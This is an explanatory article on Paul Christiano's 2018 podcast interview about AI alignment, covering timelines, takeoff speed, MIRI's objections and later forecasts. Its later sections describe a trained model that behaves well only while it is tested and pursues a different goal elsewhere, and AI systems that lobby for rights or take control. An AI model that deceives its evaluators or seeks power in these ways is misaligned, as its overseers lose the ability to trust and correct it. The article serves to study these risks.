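# Paul Christiano's 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours on AI alignment

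## The interview, its audience and what Christiano meant by alignment

On 2 October 2018, the 80,000 Hours Podcast published an almost four-hour interview by its host, Rob Wiblin, with Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI. They discussed AI alignment, the problem of building powerful AI systems that try to do what people want, and what happens if people can't solve it. Christiano gave probabilities for when machines will make human labour obsolete, argued that the change would take years rather than days, and described two training schemes that he hoped would keep advanced AI aligned.

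80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice, named for the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. The interview's main audience came from that movement. Regular listeners may already have come across Christiano through the show notes to *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an episode with one of his colleagues. The notes link to Christiano's blog and to a paper he co-wrote on training AI from human preferences.

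Christiano had recently finished a PhD in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. He worked at OpenAI, which he estimated had about 60 full-time people, and divided his time there between writing code, running experiments and thinking about which problems would matter in five, ten or twenty years. After the first session, the podcast's producer, Keiran Harris, called it his favourite episode yet, so Wiblin and Christiano recorded another 90 minutes. The interview was the longest that 80,000 Hours had released at that point.

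Christiano has since founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He was still on the board in mid-November, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

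### How machine learning produces a system

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a broad class of models, in practice a neural network, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a different model and behaves differently. The engineers also pick an objective, a rule for scoring a model's behaviour. They then use a procedure called gradient descent to search for weights that score well. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, adjusts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats.

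In symbols, if $\theta$ is the whole list of weights and $J(\theta)$ is the score, one step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$. Here $\nabla J$ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Engineers usually minimise an error instead of maximising a score, hence "descent".)

The resulting model has whichever weights the search found to score well. The engineers chose the score and the situations in which they measured it, but not how the model arrives at its answers.

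### What the word covers

Christiano defined alignment as the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what we want them to do. Because the definition depends on what a system is trying to do, a system that tries to help but makes mistakes is aligned, even if it isn't very useful, while a highly capable system that pursues something else is not.

He granted that this ought to sound easy, since people write the code and choose the training, but the difficulty starts with the measure a system is trained to score well on. His everyday example was YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which has a goal of a sort. If that goal differs from what users would want on reflection, the algorithm pushes them to spend more time on YouTube whether or not their lives get better. For a weak system, people can at least say that the goal should be to do something that looks good to the person in charge.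 Once a system knows much more than its judges, what looks good to them may differ from what is good, and Christiano thought there was no straightforward technical answer to what the system should do then.

Christiano used "safety" more broadly than "alignment", to cover everything that might go badly with AI and both political and technical remedies. An AI could do exactly what its owner wants and still make the world more dangerous, for instance by being very good at designing biological weapons and poor at helping people agree to control them. He found "safety" an unfortunate word. When he described the problem to machine-learning researchers as training AI to do what we want, they asked why anyone would call that safety, since it was just part of building good AI. He was happy with that answer but didn't see it as a reason to spend less on the work.

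### The argument for concern

Christiano came to the subject as a utilitarian who expects future populations to be very large, so he looks for events that could determine the long-run course of civilisation. Extinction is an obvious one. Another is a change in the aims of the world's most powerful agents, because agents with aims entrench themselves. He remarked that humans, for example, are already quite hard to remove. Building AI could cause such a change by accident.

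The argument for worrying about AI doesn't need all of this moral background. It begins with a forecast that machines will come to make most decisions. If they do, their goals will shape the world. The next premise is that it is easier to train a system to raise profits, draw visitors to a website or get users to press a button saying it did well than to train it to find good policies or help people figure out what they want. This is because profits and clicks can be used directly as scores. So if people hand over decisions carelessly, the world will get better and better at producing profits and clicks, and may drift away from anything they would have chosen.

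Christiano saw a tension between making AI as effective as possible and making AI that robustly does what we want. People could respond by going slowly, but anyone who settles for less effective AI falls behind. He found "arms race" too narrow a name for this competition, which doesn't require states or even conflict. If property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could stay on their own land and develop AI as slowly as they liked. In practice, faster technological progress brings a larger share of resources. Most resources are still unclaimed, and a country ten years ahead in technology would reach the ones in space first.

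The two remaining options are for developers to agree to hold back or for researchers to remove the tension by making aligned AI about as effective as unaligned AI.

Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. Shortly afterwards he guessed that without it the problem might be a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would still deploy AI as soon as it was practical. The two statements are not quite consistent, and the second seems more careful. If his guess is even roughly right, an agreement that ended all rivalry would still leave technical researchers with a lot to do.

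The premise most open to dispute is probably that competition and alignment are in tension. Customers want products that do as they ask, so competition in ordinary markets can push towards alignment as well as away from it. Christiano's worry applies most strongly to AI built to acquire influence or win conflicts, where an effective system may be quite different from a trustworthy one.

### Too easy to need work, or too hard for work to help

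When Wiblin asked for the best arguments against working on AI alignment, Christiano said he found those about opportunity cost most compelling. Engineered pandemics might be a bigger risk, and an extra person might do more good working on that. He didn't try to refute this argument, and he felt little need to settle the question because his own skills clearly suited AI.

Christiano's biggest concern about the value of alignment work was that the problem is easy and someone will solve it anyway in the normal course of building AI. He said that almost everyone in machine learning accepted that there was an alignment problem, and that their main substantive disagreement with him was over how hard it is. The intuition that it is easy rests on the fact that people build the AI, choose its training and can watch its computation, so it shouldn't be hard to stop it from trying to kill everyone.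 Christiano gave this some weight, though not much, because the difficulty depends on the details of how people train these systems. He was less patient with researchers who took the worry as an insult to their profession. He agreed that things will be fine if the field does its job, but thought that discussing the problem is part of that job.

The other objection is that the problem is so hard that early technical work won't help, and only policy can. Someone can hold both views at once, because research done now would be wasted if the problem turned out to be either very easy or very hard. Christiano replied that the problem has a significant probability of falling in between, and that people find out how hard it is by working on it. If the world is going to need a drastic policy response, people should learn this as early as possible, and a serious attempt that ran into trouble would give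 them a much better reason to act.

Christiano's answer to the optimists is that a 50% chance of everything turning out fine without special effort only halves the value of alignment work, which would still be worth doing if it was a very good use of time to begin with. His answer to the pessimists is weaker because it relies on developers and governments changing course once they hear that the problem is hard, and he was very uncertain that they would. He ranked how people behave as the second-largest source of variance in the outcome, behind the difficulty of the problem and ahead of research done in advance. He argued for the research partly because expanding it by 10% would take very few resources, while a comparable change in how people behave would be an epic project.

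Christiano still does not expect the problem to solve itself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His position is long-standing, so his judgement can't count as independent confirmation, but he has had an unusually good view of the field.

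### What he thought effective altruists got wrong

Christiano attributed the movement's mistakes to founder effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were probably the first to talk seriously about AI risk, and effective altruists had inherited their view of it, sometimes in a cruder form.

In the crude version of alignment, someone gives an AI a goal that is explicitly represented inside it, and the whole problem is choosing that goal well. This is a mistake because gradient descent uses an objective outside the model to score its behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the resulting weights contain a copy of that objective. Christiano said that MIRI didn't make this mistake. He still thought the crude version was sometimes okay to work with, since most alignment problems show up in it too.

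People also tended to ask how anyone could convey the full complexity of human values to a machine. Christiano thought the better target was corrigibility, meaning an AI's disposition to help people understand, correct and redirect it. A corrigible AI needs to understand what it means for people to stay informed and in control, but it doesn't need a finished theory of what is valuable, because people can keep working that out. How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts people to do so. Christiano noticed that machine-learning researchers tend to propose something like corrigibility immediately (don't kill everyone, help us see what's going on), but he warned that it is much more complicated than that first reaction suggests.

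Christiano had once held the view he was criticising. In his second appearance on the podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*), he recalled believing six years earlier that an AI had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He listed this among the conclusions he had reached by reasoning incorrectly.

He also thought effective altruists overestimated the chance that AI would suddenly concentrate power in one project. He expected AI and the chaos accompanying it to be spread widely. This is a disagreement about a forecast, and he was less inclined to call their view an error.

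### Whether an unaligned AI would be worthless

Some people in machine learning and academia feel that a sophisticated AI with drives of its own would be a fine successor to humanity, much as humans are an improvement over bacteria. Christiano thought the alignment community had been too dismissive of this view. The usual reply is that such an AI might exterminate life on Earth and fill the universe with paperclips. He thought neither side had engaged with how hard the moral question is, and he rated it the top problem in moral philosophy.

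Christiano did not favour building such an AI. The decision would be more or less irreversible, and if the resulting future were half as good as a human one, that would still be half as bad as extinction. He was interested in whether any kind of unaligned AI would be nearly as good as an aligned one, and he had a thought experiment to show that at least one would.

Suppose the universe contains a huge number of copies of our solar system, and evolution went a little differently in each, producing civilisations with somewhat different values. Each civilisation simulates many further runs of evolution, searches the results for a civilisation that would adopt this same policy, and hands its world over to that one. Across all the participants, the same mixture of values ends up in charge as before, but in different places. The new residents already run on computers, so they can do for themselves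 what their predecessors would have needed an AI to do, and nobody has risked building an AI with goals that no one values. The search for civilisations that would adopt the same policy is essential, because a civilisation that handed its world to a random species would get nothing back.

Christiano said that nobody can actually do this, because nobody can sample from the distribution that evolution on Earth drew from. The argument also requires people to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as though they didn't yet know which values they would have, and Wiblin wondered why someone who just wants what they want should agree to that. Christiano answered that a commitment made before learning one's values would have served those values on average. He warned that this part of the conversation was very weird. If the argument works, it shows only that a good unaligned AI is possible. Knowing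 which unaligned AIs are good would be useful as a plan B in case alignment fails.

Christiano also had the more practical fear that AI systems trained to be personable and persuasive might make moving pleas for rights and property, whatever they really want. Both men thought AI systems would probably deserve moral consideration at some point. Wiblin distinguished this from giving them control, saying that he wants pigs to have good lives but wouldn't give them lots of GDP to organise. Christiano accepted the distinction but doubted that public debate would preserve it, especially since the AIs themselves would be the most effective lobbyists. He described these as 40% views rather than 80% views.

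### How the interview reached people

In the 80,000 Hours show notes, Wiblin called the episode "the top resource I'm going to refer people to" if they wanted to help shape the development of AI and understand the problem better. When Christiano returned in August 2019, Wiblin and Harris described the first interview as very popular, without giving a figure, and Wiblin suggested that newcomers start with it because the second used more jargon. 80,000 Hours rebroadcast the episode in January 2020 with the same recommendation. It is also the third instalment of the organisation's compilation on AI, under the title *Paul Christiano on finding real solutions to the AI alignment problem* (2018).

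In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Christiano for a project on optimism about AI. Bergal (2019) wrote up the interview that September in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gives much the same reasoning as he gave Wiblin, that few things can make the world irreversibly worse and messing up alignment is one of them. Bensinger (2019) started a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, about part of the second podcast. It drew five comments.

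The rebroadcasts and compilations are evidence that the interview circulated, though they came from 80,000 Hours itself, and they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Wiblin himself, who already knew Christiano's writing, said he felt he was learning a great deal and was now better placed to make a difference. When Christiano argued during the recording that AI systems might end up owning resources by default, Wiblin admitted that he had barely thought about the issue and needed to think about it more.

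## Timelines and gradual takeoff

Christiano put the chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years (by 2028) at about 15%, and within 20 years (by 2038) at about 35%. He gave chances by a date instead of a median year because he thought they mattered more for decisions. If labour became obsolete in his sense, he expected workers' share of GDP to fall from about two thirds to roughly zero, with the owners of capital receiving the rest.

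He considered these numbers tentative. He had them ready only because people had asked him before, and he thought he would quite likely change them over the coming year. He didn't think he had done the kind of analysis that others should defer to. His view was very aggressive compared with the world at large, but somewhere in the middle among the people whose thinking he most respected. He couldn't see why people on either side were so confident.

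Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete by 2028 and a 35% chance by 2038. If people still need to work after 2028, his forecasts imply a chance of (0.35 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 24%, for the following decade. Assuming a constant rate within each decade, the forecasts work out to about 1.6% a year before 2028 and 2.7% a year after. He thought people would probably still need to work in 2028, so that outcome would be only weak evidence against his forecast. He also thought the danger would come earlier than these dates, because people could make an irreversible mistake one or two years before labour is obsolete.

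Wiblin asked about a widely shared blog post that predicted investment in AI would soon collapse. Christiano said he would happily bet against it, though he put the chance that the wave of enthusiasm at the time would continue until human-level AI at somewhat less than 50%. He thought pessimists were making a bad comparison, because a list of things people can do and AI can't will look long until the very end. He preferred to ask how large existing models were compared with a brain, and what one should expect from something that size.

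### Why short timelines might deserve extra work

Christiano argued that if AI arrives surprisingly soon, each person who prepared matters more because few others will have invested much. If it arrives in 50 years, other people will rediscover today's results anyway. He described a one-year head start that shrinks to 11 months after five years and to eight months after ten. If his own estimates of 15% and 35% were right, he said, AI was "absurdly neglected".

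A similar argument favours preparing for a fast takeoff, in which nobody has time for last-minute research. Christiano thought this argument was weaker, perhaps a factor of two, because early work also helps people rushing to do research later. The argument for focusing on short timelines doesn't make them more likely. It also has a drawback he didn't dwell on, which is that if there are only ten years, a research programme that needs fifteen would finish too late to help.

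Five years later, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, which Christiano took to mean capturing about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He answered 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Building a Dyson sphere is harder than making human labour obsolete, since it needs an enormous amount of physical industry, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2018. Christiano called the new figures made up. He had come up with them six to nine months earlier, and when he multiplied out some other guesses during the interview, he got something closer to 60% by 2040. He didn't know which he would endorse on reflection.

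### What "slow" meant

How abruptly AI overtakes people is a separate question from when it does. Someone could expect AI to have little effect for 40 years and then overtake people within a week. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with large economic effects to AI that can do everything people can do. Many people worried about alignment expected it to take days, weeks or months. Christiano was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, by which he meant perhaps two years.

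Most people would call the gradual takeoff Paul Christiano expected fast. He agreed with his opponents that progress would explode once human-level AI existed, but disagreed with them about the period just before. In his view, weaker AI would already have transformed the world before human-level AI arrived, and the first human-level system would give its owner a modest advantage.

He had given a more precise version in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has experienced. The researcher Tom Davidson later built a model that gives a similar timescale. He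 predicted about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

### The arguments for a gradual takeoff

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* makes much the same case as the interview. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to it at length in September 2021 and raised some of the best objections.

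Christiano argued mainly from history that people can make a bad version of something before they can make a great one. Bad computers came before fast ones, and unreliable, expensive explosives came before big ones. He thought this held best for things that people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world once jumped suddenly, but nobody was trying to maximise it, and how much a dedicated learner could know didn't jump in the same way. Since companies care a great deal about how useful their AI is, he expected its usefulness to rise without a sudden jump.

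Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as by far the strongest exception to gradual progress, though he thought people exaggerated the size of the jump. He also thought there were good physical reasons to expect that jump in advance, and he had seen no comparable reasons for AI. Yudkowsky objected that worse versions of a technology can exist without mattering, so its effects could be abrupt even if the technology improved smoothly. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep early AI from changing much of the economy, so that growth would look normal until an AI was strong enough to bypass people.

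People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution, where apes accomplished little until a slightly different ape built a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution selected primates for the things primates do, and that the ability to accumulate culture was a by-product. If evolution had been selecting for civilisation, he thought, less intelligent animals would have built worse civilisations earlier. Monkeys fail to build them largely because of how they imitate each other and how much they forget. AI developers will select for usefulness directly, so he expected any similar jump to come early, at a level well below human intelligence.

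Yudkowsky thought this explained away too much. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could master nuclear physics, so such changes exist and AI developers may stumble on one. This seems right, but it doesn't show that developers will get no valuable AI before they find such a change. Christiano partly conceded the point about speed. He told Patel that a domesticated chimpanzee doing its best to be a good employee would be worth quite a lot. But he also said that the gap between chimpanzees and humans might be smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so he still expected a fairly abrupt change.

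Christiano's remaining argument is that AI systems are much better than people at some things and much worse at others, so they become useful for different tasks at different times. Many people instead picture AI as a person who makes mistakes some fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. In that picture, the AI stays nearly useless until $\epsilon$ falls below some threshold, and then it can suddenly replace people. Christiano attributed the expectation of a sudden change to this picture of AI. Yudkowsky gave the opposing example of a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations, which he considered almost worthless. Particular jobs clearly have thresholds like this, but a sudden takeoff would require a great many jobs to have them at about the same level of capability.

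### The crow that does science

Christiano's view requires that AI have huge effects while still much less sophisticated than a person, and he used chess to make this plausible. A simple program using far less computation than an insect's brain beats every human at chess, which people once thought drew on all of human intelligence. Humans get a lot out of the faculties they use to play, but those faculties evolved for moving about and dealing with other people and are poorly suited to the game.

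Human brains are better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much, and they evolved for neither. So a system with only a crow's intelligence, designed entirely for science and engineering, could conceivably beat people at both. Christiano guessed that technological progress would become extremely fast with brains at least ten times smaller than ours, and he thought a hundred or a thousand times smaller was plausible.

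The comparison with chess is weakest when solutions are hard to check. A chess program can consider a huge number of moves because the rules are fixed and it can quickly score the positions they lead to. Christiano imagined a computer generating a billion possible solutions per second to a technical problem, which helps only if something can tell the good ones from the bad. The analogy should therefore work best for mathematics and software, and worst for problems where testing an idea takes months in a laboratory.

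### The speed argument

When Wiblin asked which counterargument worried him most, Christiano said that takeoff could be fast even if progress were smooth, with no special leap at human level. Every three months, AI might become equivalent to an animal with a brain twice as large. A tenfold increase would take $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings, or about 10 months. In his rough scale of nature, each tenfold increase is one step along the sequence from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. At that speed, AI could go from barely useful to strategically decisive while its developer kept it secret for nine months.

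With doublings every 6 to 12 months, the same step takes 20 to 40 months, which gives competitors time to catch up and governments time to notice. Christiano thought the cost of AI was falling at this rate. Yet in the transition he sketched for Wiblin, AI learns as well as a crow one year and takes over science the next. Falling costs alone would not easily produce such a fast change. Spending would also have to rise rapidly, or crow-level AI would already have to be nearly good enough to do science. He warned that the sketch wasn't very accurate, but the discrepancy shows how close his gradual takeoff is to a fast one.

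Christiano gave a probability of about 1/4 that one developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. He rounded this to 1/3 a moment later, where others might say 2/3. He thought these numbers were close enough that both sides should prefer policies that work whether or not a developer gains such a lead.

### What a gradual takeoff changes

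A fast takeoff is like pressing a button once, after which the AI either destroys the world or doesn't. Christiano describes a gradual takeoff, in which people press a new button every day. A mistake would do serious harm, but it wouldn't end the world until perhaps the 60th button, so researchers could see weaker systems fail and learn from them.

In exchange, the technical problem gets broader. A developer with no lead has to make AI safe for whatever people want to use it for while competing with everyone else's AI, whereas one with a huge lead could limit its AI to a few well-defined jobs. The developer with no lead also can't use a human-level system to take over the internet, because much dumber AIs will already have taken over the computers that were easy to take.

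A gradual takeoff would also change the politics. Christiano pictured a few companies selling AI to very large numbers of users, including armies and police forces, rather than two projects racing to a finish line. Governments might treat AI like any other strategic industry and not nationalise it. But an agreement on safety would then have to last for years in a functioning economy, and each party would have to believe that the others were keeping it.

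Christiano was pessimistic about agreements that rely on trust. An American researcher may know that a colleague is honest, but that wouldn't reassure someone in the Chinese defence establishment who suspects that the agreement is a cover. Inspecting code wouldn't remove that suspicion either. A company could show all the code running on its computers but have written the real code somewhere else, so the inspector would need to watch the whole process, and would then have seen enough to copy the research.

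Christiano saw two solutions. Companies can keep their secrets but accept embedded monitors and protection for whistleblowers, a balance that is very hard to strike. Or they can let everything leak, but then somebody must compensate the leader for giving up its lead, or the leader must accept the loss to make the world safer. This second option is easier when every company thinks it is behind and hardest when every company thinks it is ahead. Christiano wanted companies to start making themselves easy to verify before anyone demanded it, and he knew of none that had really tried.

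### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement that would be settled before the world changed radically. Christiano gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, according to his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). A bet on that could take decades to settle. The best short-term question they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance of gold at 8% and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

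In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that a prediction market on whether an AI would reach this level had resolved to yes, and that Christiano had confirmed it.

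Yudkowsky had given the winning outcome twice Christiano's probability, so he gains one bit under the scoring they used. That isn't much, and both men had thought about the question only briefly. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, with a smaller change if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had also said that a gold would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated proof. The result is better evidence that his timelines were too long than that he was wrong about takeoff.

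### The forecast against late 2026

Capabilities have risen steeply and mostly linearly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, from OpenAI. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. By 17 November, Epoch rated OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Anthropic's. This is close to Christiano's prediction that the leading system would be surrounded by others almost as good.

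AI hacking is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, to secure their software, because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. So for about two months one company could choose who used an unusually dangerous system, which Christiano had thought unlikely. This fell far short of a decisive advantage, but seven months is uncomfortably close to the nine months in his argument about speed.

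AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so several forecasters have brought their dates forward. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a laboratory would rather keep than all its human programmers. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its earlier and very aggressive scenario. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Spreading the probability in Christiano's 2018 forecast evenly over the years gives about a 3% chance that human labour becomes obsolete between now and then. Automating AI research is an easier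 milestone, but that doesn't obviously explain a tenfold difference.

The wider economy has changed much less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. If this doesn't yet count as a very significant economic impact, Christiano's two-year transition hasn't begun, and labour probably won't be obsolete before 2029. These figures wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky, because he expected the economy to look normal until the end.

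Christiano was most clearly wrong about what people would see first. He thought that AI in 2018 was at roughly the level of insects, and that the best warning would be systems that learn as well as a lizard or a mouse. He expected flexible robots to then spread through factories, warehouses and building sites. The systems that alarmed people in 2026 write software, prove theorems and break into computers, and their developers did not build them by matching the abilities of successively more complex animals. Christiano's argument from chess was a better guide than his comparison with animals.

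Christiano foresaw that people would struggle to agree on what the warning signs meant. He said that an AI matching a mouse in a laboratory wouldn't impress people much, because a mouse copes with a huge range of situations that are difficult to reproduce in a test. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin ran into the same difficulty with far more capable systems. Models that do very well on clean tasks still struggle with messy ones, and some of the best attempts to measure the gap use simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

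## Whether systems built by machine learning can be aligned

Much of Christiano's research concerned the possibility that powerful AI would come from machine learning much like that of 2018. He called this prosaic AI, meaning AI built by scaling up known methods, with no fundamental surprise about the nature of intelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he presented it as a goal for research, without insisting that AI would arrive this way. The research question was how people could get AI to do what they want if known methods turn out to be enough to build it.

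Researchers can work on alignment without knowing how the AI will work inside. Christiano imagined AI developers handing them a black box that takes inputs and produces outputs. Someone scores the outputs, and the box adjusts over time to score better. An alignment method designed for this box would apply to any system that fits the description, even one very different from anything built in 2018.

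Christiano gave three reasons for starting with prosaic AI. It is concrete, so researchers don't have to speculate about future breakthroughs. Gradient descent will probably be one ingredient of any powerful AI, so people who can't use it safely will likely struggle whatever else they invent. And if known methods go further than people expect, powerful AI will take the world somewhat by surprise, leaving little time to do alignment work later.

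Work on aligning machine learning systems might become obsolete. Expert systems, which use a large set of rules to combine facts, once looked promising to many researchers, and someone who had spent the 1960s trying to align them would have picked the wrong technology. Christiano didn't think this would have been so bad. If AI takes 50 years to build, the details of the earliest alignment work don't matter much. Many of the philosophical difficulties are the same for expert systems and neural networks. A field that solved alignment for one technique, then moved on to the next 15 years later, would also get useful practice. He guessed that someone surveying AI techniques in 1990 would have given neural networks more than 10% of their attention, and that alignment work on them would still apply. This argument is stronger for a large field than for the small one that existed in 2018, where each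 person working on the wrong technique was a significant loss.

### Whether known methods could reach human level

Christiano's main evidence that known methods could produce general intelligence was that evolution, a similar process, had already done so. Evolution varied genomes at random, kept the ones whose organisms reproduced most, and repeated this until it produced humans. He was willing to bet that a similar search with enough computing power would produce everything in human cognition.

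A naive estimate of how much computing power is enough, based on the neurons in the brains of all animals that have ever lived, is about 20 orders of magnitude more than the machine-learning experiments of 2018 used. That is about 66 doublings, which would take 33 to 66 years if the cost of computing halved every 6 to 12 months. This is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because spending more money would shorten the time and Christiano thought evolution had probably used more computation than engineers would need.

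One objection is that computers can't supply an environment as rich as the one in which humans evolved. Christiano replied that most of the interesting complexity came from other organisms, which a simulation of evolution would already include. Real physics takes a lot of computation to simulate, but our ancestors didn't depend on its details. If materials had broken according to some other complicated rule, it would have made little difference until people began building technology that relied on how materials break, and by then they were already intelligent.

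Counting neurons might also miss most of the computation, if a lot of it happens inside each neuron or while the brain develops. Christiano thought this was unlikely because the brain spends a huge amount of energy sending signals over long distances, which would be a strange waste if it did most of its computing some other way. Each signal carries only a few bits, mostly in its timing, so researchers have a reasonable idea of how much information the brain moves.

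The most interesting objection is that evolution may have been very lucky. Perhaps almost no planets produce intelligent life, but anyone asking how often it evolves must live on one that did. Christiano answered with the example of octopuses, which he took from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are quite smart, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm. Since substantial intelligence evolved separately in both lines, any extremely unlikely step probably came before that worm. Someone could still argue that going from octopus-level to human-level intelligence took luck, but this would be no reason to expect machine learning to get stuck near its 2018 level.

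Christiano was more worried about abilities that take a long time to test. Evolution could test different kinds of curiosity or play over whole lifetimes and keep the ones that helped people learn. An engineer who had to simulate many human lifetimes to evaluate each design might need far too much computing to complete the search. This is why he was confident that enough computing would work but gave the 2018 wave of enthusiasm less than an even chance of lasting until human-level AI.

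### Why MIRI thought the project was doomed

MIRI largely agreed with Christiano about whether machine learning could produce powerful AI, but thought people would almost certainly fail to align AI built that way. MIRI's researchers therefore wanted to understand good reasoning directly, instead of searching for a network that happens to do it. They worked on decision theory and on what it means to be an agent that is physically part of the world it reasons about. They also thought machine learning might be so inefficient that a completely different approach could compete with it. Christiano doubted this. He expected that there was some easiest way for society to build AI, and that the job would get harder the further an approach moved from it.

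MIRI had two main arguments that prosaic AI can't be aligned. One is that even a perfect objective may produce a system that wants something else. Let $D$ be the distribution of situations used in training, and let $s(x,a)$ be a perfect score for taking action $a$ in situation $x$. Training looks for a model $f$ with a high average score

$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,s(x,f(x))\,].$$

If two models $f$ and $g$ act identically in every situation that $D$ can produce, then $J(f)=J(g)$, however good $s$ is. One might aim for what people want, while the other has a different goal and merely behaves well during training. They may act very differently in situations that $D$ can't produce.

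A mundane version of this already happens. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the features of the disease. MIRI worried about the same failure in a system that makes sophisticated plans, and used human beings as its example. Evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, and their drives led them to do so successfully in the environment of the time. But those drives didn't include a simple desire to have as many descendants as possible, and now that the environment has changed, people use contraception and care about art. Anyone who had run evolution to get creatures devoted to reproduction would be very disappointed.

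MIRI's other argument is that nobody has a perfect objective, and that constructing one already involves solving the hard part of alignment. Christiano hoped to get a good objective by combining several people or AI systems into an overseer that makes better decisions than any of them alone. Amplification is meant to do this, as is debate in a different way. MIRI replied that this combining step is the hard part. It argued that any scheme for prosaic AI has to include some answer to what an aligned system would do with unlimited computation, so researchers should solve that problem first. They would then either have a more direct route to aligned AI or know that there isn't one. Christiano didn't have a rebuttal to this. He agreed that whether the combining step works was an open question, and thought research like MIRI's could help answer it.

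### Searching for failures

Christiano accepted that the analogy with evolution shows a possible problem, but not that it shows the problem would resist attempts to solve it, because nothing in evolution resembles a serious attempt. Engineers can choose which situations to train a system on. They can use adversarial training, in which a person or another AI creates situations meant to make the system behave badly, and the system then trains on those as well.

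In the analogy, a breeder about as smart as humans notices that people seem to care about art. The breeder creates environments with endless opportunities to make art, and selects against anyone who makes it and has no children. In terms of the formula, the breeder adds to $D$ the situations where $f$ and $g$ differ. Bergal (2019) reports that Christiano replied similarly that if people tried, they could probably breed animals that were slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile.

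Adversarial training can only remove the failures that someone provokes. The system also mustn't be able to tell the constructed situations from real ones, or it could behave well only when tested. Christiano called the problem challenging and said it wasn't obvious researchers would succeed. According to Bergal, he was relatively optimistic about two other tools, verification and interpretability. Interpretability means examining a network's internal workings to understand how it reaches its answers.

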